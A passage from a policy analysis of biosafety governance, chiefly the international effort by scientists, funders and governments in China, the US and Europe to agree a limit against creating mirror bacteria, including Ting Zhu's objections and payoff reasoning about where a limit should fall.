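The deaths are weak evidence about how Chinese scientists handle dangerous viruses. The 2026 regulation covers only medical techniques used on people, so pathogen laboratories come under other rules, including the biosecurity law. Mei's parents were desperate to help her and willing to pay, and success would have brought the researchers fame, whereas virologists don't have patients' families offering them money. Judging a safe dose for a child also takes very different skills from keeping a virus inside a laboratory.

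In the United States, too, a failure in one field of research can be poor evidence about safety in another. Jesse Gelsinger's death in a 1999 trial exposed failures in American gene therapy, but the accidents of 2014 were much better evidence of how federal laboratories stored anthrax.

If hospitals conceal deaths because they expect little trouble unless the public finds out, a laboratory director might conceal an infection for the same reason. Concealing an infection would matter much more, because other people could catch the virus before officials knew about it. This is an inference from hospitals, though, and the Wuhan institute's use of lower containment for some bat viruses is more direct evidence about laboratories. Estimating the risk ratio for pathogen research would require inspection reports and records of accidents and staff infections, both from Chinese laboratories and from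 the American laboratories whose work might move there.

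## Mirror bacteria: agreeing a limit before anyone can cross it

Scientists in China, the United States and Europe are trying to agree that mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet, should never be made. If they succeed, the limit will be in place before any country has work to stop or a laboratory that could take on work banned elsewhere.

### Why mirror bacteria might escape control

Molecules in living things bind to one another by shape, much as a right-hand glove fits only a right hand, and immune systems detect germs this way. As Zimmer (2024) explained in The New York Times, the body's sensors bind to left-handed proteins and right-handed DNA, so they might not detect a mirror cell at all. Such a cell would find little food inside a person, but some biologists suspect there would be enough for it to grow slowly, with nothing to stop it. Plants and other animals have similar sensors.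 Because of the same mismatch in shape, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria in soil or water could not infect a mirror one, amoebae could not digest it, and most antibiotics would probably fail against it.

WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that mirror life cannot evolve from ordinary life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. Only a laboratory could create it, so a limit that everyone obeyed would remove the danger. A similar limit would not remove the danger from pandemic viruses, which also arise in nature.

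Scientists disagree about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, said the evidence that they would evade immune systems isn't strong. Short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune reactions in some animal studies. He also thinks several common antibiotics would work and expects drug-resistant germs to be the greater threat.

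Ireland (2026) reported in *Danger in the mirror* that early computer simulations contradict Perrin on antibiotics, but that the evidence on immunity is less certain. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants to test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which scientists can do without making anything close to a mirror cell. Until those tests produce results, the case for a limit rests more on how bad the harm could be than on how likely it is.

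RAND, an American research organisation, published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* on 17 November 2026. The guide estimates that mirror life is ten to 30 years away (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026). Zimmer reported the same range almost two years earlier, in December 2024, so it is evidently a rough guess. WHO says creating mirror life would take at least a decade, large investments and major technical advances.

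### From a warning to a norm

The warning began when Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took his concerns to Open Philanthropy, which funds research on threats to humanity. Open Philanthropy brought together immunologists, plant biologists, scientists who were working on mirror cells and others, and they spent weeks trying to prove the fear wrong. "We've all done our best to shoot it down," the evolutionary biologist Vaughn Cooper told Zimmer. "And we failed."

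In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. They came from ten countries and included 16 members of national academies and two Nobel laureates, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell, gave up the project, though she still found the idea "inherently incredibly cool".

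Others soon took up the warning. In February 2025, participants at a conference named after the 1975 Asilomar meeting signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the scientists' analysis and supported its main findings. More meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and the University of Manchester in September. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further than the Asilomar statement by recommending a precautionary global moratorium.

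Several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at mirror life. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that someone might misuse. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) want as many funders as possible to make the pledge, because a scientist refused by one could otherwise turn to another. American stem cell scientists turned to other funders in this way after 2001.

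Governments have moved more slowly. The strictest measure is a US policy of July 2026 that denies federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the secretary-general, proposed a global forum to define "red lines". By December 2026, no government appeared to have made creating mirror organisms a crime, and no treaty appeared to mention them.

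NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) explains that the Biological Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its user's intent instead of listing pathogens or technologies, so it can cover hostile uses of new ones such as mirror biology. But it would not stop a scientist who wanted mirror bacteria for making medicines. Some experts have suggested using the convention to ban mirror cells altogether. The convention's members hold their next review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*.

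### Why a race might not start

Cuéllar and colleagues contrast mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons. When six countries asked the United Nations to deal with atomic energy in January 1946, the United States had already used the bomb and other governments wanted one. The first treaty to limit nuclear testing did not take effect until 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1970. Nobody has mirror bacteria, and a country that made them would gain little.

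The main suggested use for mirror bacteria is to produce mirror molecules, some of which might make good drugs, but chemists can already make such molecules without the bacteria. As a weapon, mirror bacteria would also threaten the attacker's own people and crops. WHO thinks it would probably be impossible to protect every species at risk, so no country could count on shielding itself. This is the case in the earlier payoff table where the product is worth nothing and neither country gains by hurrying.

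Governments on three continents once funded work toward mirror bacteria. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that aimed to build mirror cells. China's National Natural Science Foundation supported work on mirror versions of life's basic molecular processes, and the European Commission funded a consortium with similar goals. *Mirror-Image Life* (Ball, 2023) described a Chinese biochemist who hoped to assemble mirror parts into cell-like entities that could copy themselves.

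The challenge and the possible drugs attracted these scientists, and nobody has suggested that they wanted a weapon. Adamala's group was still interested in the work but stopped because it came to fear the consequences. If most biologists came to agree with Perrin that the danger was modest, scientists might take up the work again, and countries could then compete to be first.

The payoff argument also assumes that whoever makes the organism cares about surviving it. A terrorist group might not, and a reckless scientist might not believe the warnings. For now, the difficulty of the work is a stronger protection than any norm. Cuéllar and colleagues think that even an effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, could only bring forward the date when mirror bacteria can be made. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects progress to reduce the cost, which would let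 more people try.

### Ting Zhu's objection

The biochemist in Ball's article was Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, a leading researcher on mirror molecules. In September 2025, the week of the Manchester meeting, Zhu (2025) argued in detail in *Nature* against early limits on research. He writes that prohibiting anything that could endanger health or the environment "should be uncontroversial", and he has joined more than a dozen scientists in a voluntary effort to prevent it. But he opposes a moratorium on basic research to guard against something so distant.

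He thinks a mirror organism "lies well beyond the reach of present-day science". Like Devaraj and colleagues, he points out that nobody can yet build even an ordinary cell from parts. His own group has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in every cell. In 2025 it was still years from succeeding.

Zhu also thinks a halt would sacrifice real benefits. Dozens of mirror molecules are in development as drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases. They tend to provoke a milder immune response than ordinary molecules. He suggests other uses, including calorie-free sweeteners, durable data storage and enzymes that break down plastic.

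He compares an early moratorium to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. If dangers this remote justified stopping basic research, he argues, governments would have to restrict much of chemistry, physics and computer science. He would rather update the rules as knowledge grows, with a checkpoint when somebody first assembles an ordinary self-copying cell. He expects governments would still have time to regulate mirror organisms after that, and scientists would by then have better tools for detecting and destroying them.

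The electricity comparison overlooks that an escaped mirror bacterium might be impossible to recall, whereas a city can switch off a dangerous power line. The checkpoint is a more serious proposal, but it depends on how long governments would have afterwards to agree a limit. The two nuclear treaties came 17 and 24 years after the UN took up the question. An agreement on mirror life should be easier, since no government is known to want mirror life, but five years might still be too short.

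Zhu's article declares competing interests, and a limit on mirror ribosomes would end a project he has pursued for a decade, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it. The disagreement does not divide China from the West, since some Western critics also oppose early restrictions, and some of them have commercial interests too. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes Sven Klussmann and David Van Valen, who both work for companies developing mirror-molecule drugs. Klussmann opposes restricting research too early, and Van Valen thinks most of the concerns are "overblown". The same entry also quotes Gigi Gronvall, the critic of the American pathogen policy, who considers bans on research and funding premature.

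### Where to draw the line

Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 scientists, co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, so he does not want to stop research on mirror molecules. He told BBC Science Focus that they are "very useful and not very dangerous", whereas mirror bacteria are the reverse. WHO likewise says that mirror molecules are not a focus of concern. The remaining question is how far research may go towards a mirror bacterium.

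Zhu is therefore partly arguing against a broader halt than many supporters of a limit want. His worry still has some basis, because Zimmer reported that the 38 had called for a ban on research that could lead to a mirror organism, and that might include Zhu's own work.

The mirror ribosome is the most disputed point. Zhu expects it to greatly speed up drug discovery by producing mirror molecules in quantity. But a mirror cell would need one too, and WHO reports that some scientists regard making it as a red line. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records an American workshop held in September 2025. One speaker thought the mirror ribosome might be the right place to stop, while another said that large technical hurdles might remain after it was built. Several wanted better evidence before judging the threat.

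Three possible limits have different costs:

| Where the limit would fall | Who supports it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At the mirror organism itself | Most scientists in the debate | Leaves little margin if someone goes slightly too far |
| At the mirror ribosome | Some biosecurity experts | Gives up a possible source of new drugs |
| At a later date, with a review once someone builds an ordinary cell | Zhu | Leaves less time to agree on rules |

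Oehm does not want the line drawn "just before the final bad outcome". Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes, but told Ireland he could accept their use in drug production if nobody ever put one into a living organism or a synthetic cell. Someone would have to check that promise in every country with a capable laboratory. Another idea under discussion is limiting how much mirror DNA companies may make and sell, which would require watching suppliers instead of every scientist.

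An early limit is safer but harder to maintain, because the work it forbids is more valuable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mirror ribosome is worth 6 to the first country to make one, and that each country that makes one creates a danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by 2. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both go ahead, each has an even chance of being first and gets 3 − 4 = −1 on average, so both would prefer a limit. But a country that breaks the limit alone gets 6 − 2 = 4, so the limit holds only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 4.

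Governments could also reduce the benefit of making a mirror ribosome. If chemists found other ways to produce most mirror drugs, and a mirror ribosome were worth only 1, a country that made one alone would get 1 − 2 = −1. WHO thinks better chemical methods could supply enough mirror molecules for medicine. Funding those methods might protect a limit better than threatening whoever breaks it, particularly when the two countries distrust each other's inspectors.

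### How China and Russia have responded

Chinese scientists have been involved from the start. WHO lists China among the countries where the 38 worked, and Weiwen Zhang and Xinguang Zhu (a different person from Ting Zhu) co-wrote the article. Cuéllar and colleagues say leading scientists in China now agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria.

Chenli Liu, who heads the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is one of four co-chairs of an international group that is drafting policy recommendations. The others are a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, a former South African member of parliament and the president of the European Research Council. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, all four serve in their individual capacity, so Liu's role does not commit his institute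 or his government. The Chinese government does not seem to have taken a public position on mirror bacteria. Officials might be able to block research on them under the 2021 biosecurity law, without a new law.

Russian coverage in October 2026 was mixed. The daily Kommersant relayed the scientists' warning without objection. Five days later the state news agency RIA Novosti ran a headline in which a commentator named Shmakov said that a total ban on developing mirror life would only do harm. The article explained the dangers, but also described how mirror cells might live for long periods inside a patient and make medicine in a tumour. WHO considers such treatments speculative. The headline shows that someone can make a case for the organism itself, and that others may dispute the judgement that it has "little use", but a headline in state media is not government policy.

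Both governments might also ask who is behind the campaign. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit whose advisers are among the 38 scientists, requested the National Academies workshop and supports the Carnegie group. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a meeting in Geneva, noted that much of the recent activity is associated with philanthropies concerned about human extinction. These ties don't affect whether the biology is right, but a Chinese or Russian official who wanted to reject a limit could present the limit as a project of Western donors.

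At the same meeting, someone asked how the rest of the world could hold the few capable countries to account. Two speakers cited the Montreal Protocol, which phased out gases that damage the ozone layer, as a treaty whose broad benefits kept countries complying. A limit on mirror bacteria would also benefit everyone, but limiting mirror ribosomes would burden countries less evenly, because those with the strongest research would give up the most.

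### How much the agreement has been tested

It is easy to agree not to do something that nobody can do yet. Most people who have promised not to make mirror bacteria could not have made them anyway, just as China gave up nothing when it accepted the 14-day limit on embryo research.

The scientists who abandoned their projects gave something up, so their decision is better evidence than a signature on a statement. There is also no sign so far that their work has moved elsewhere. In October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody pursuing mirror bacteria, and in February 2026 Ireland reported that the scientists behind the warning believed nobody was. RIA Novosti says some groups are working towards mirror life, but its examples are still only molecules, Chinese enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. Success may be decades away, though, so two years is a short time in which to look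 for displacement.

Support for a limit will be tested if a mirror ribosome starts to look profitable. American officials who fear falling behind China in biotechnology would then have a reason to oppose the limit, and Chinese officials could reason the same way. Because one of the best-known attempts to build a mirror ribosome is in Hangzhou, an American proposal to stop at the ribosome could arouse the same suspicion of a "closed shop" that some Europeans felt in the 1970s. That suspicion may be easier to overcome now than after a company in either country has a drug to sell.
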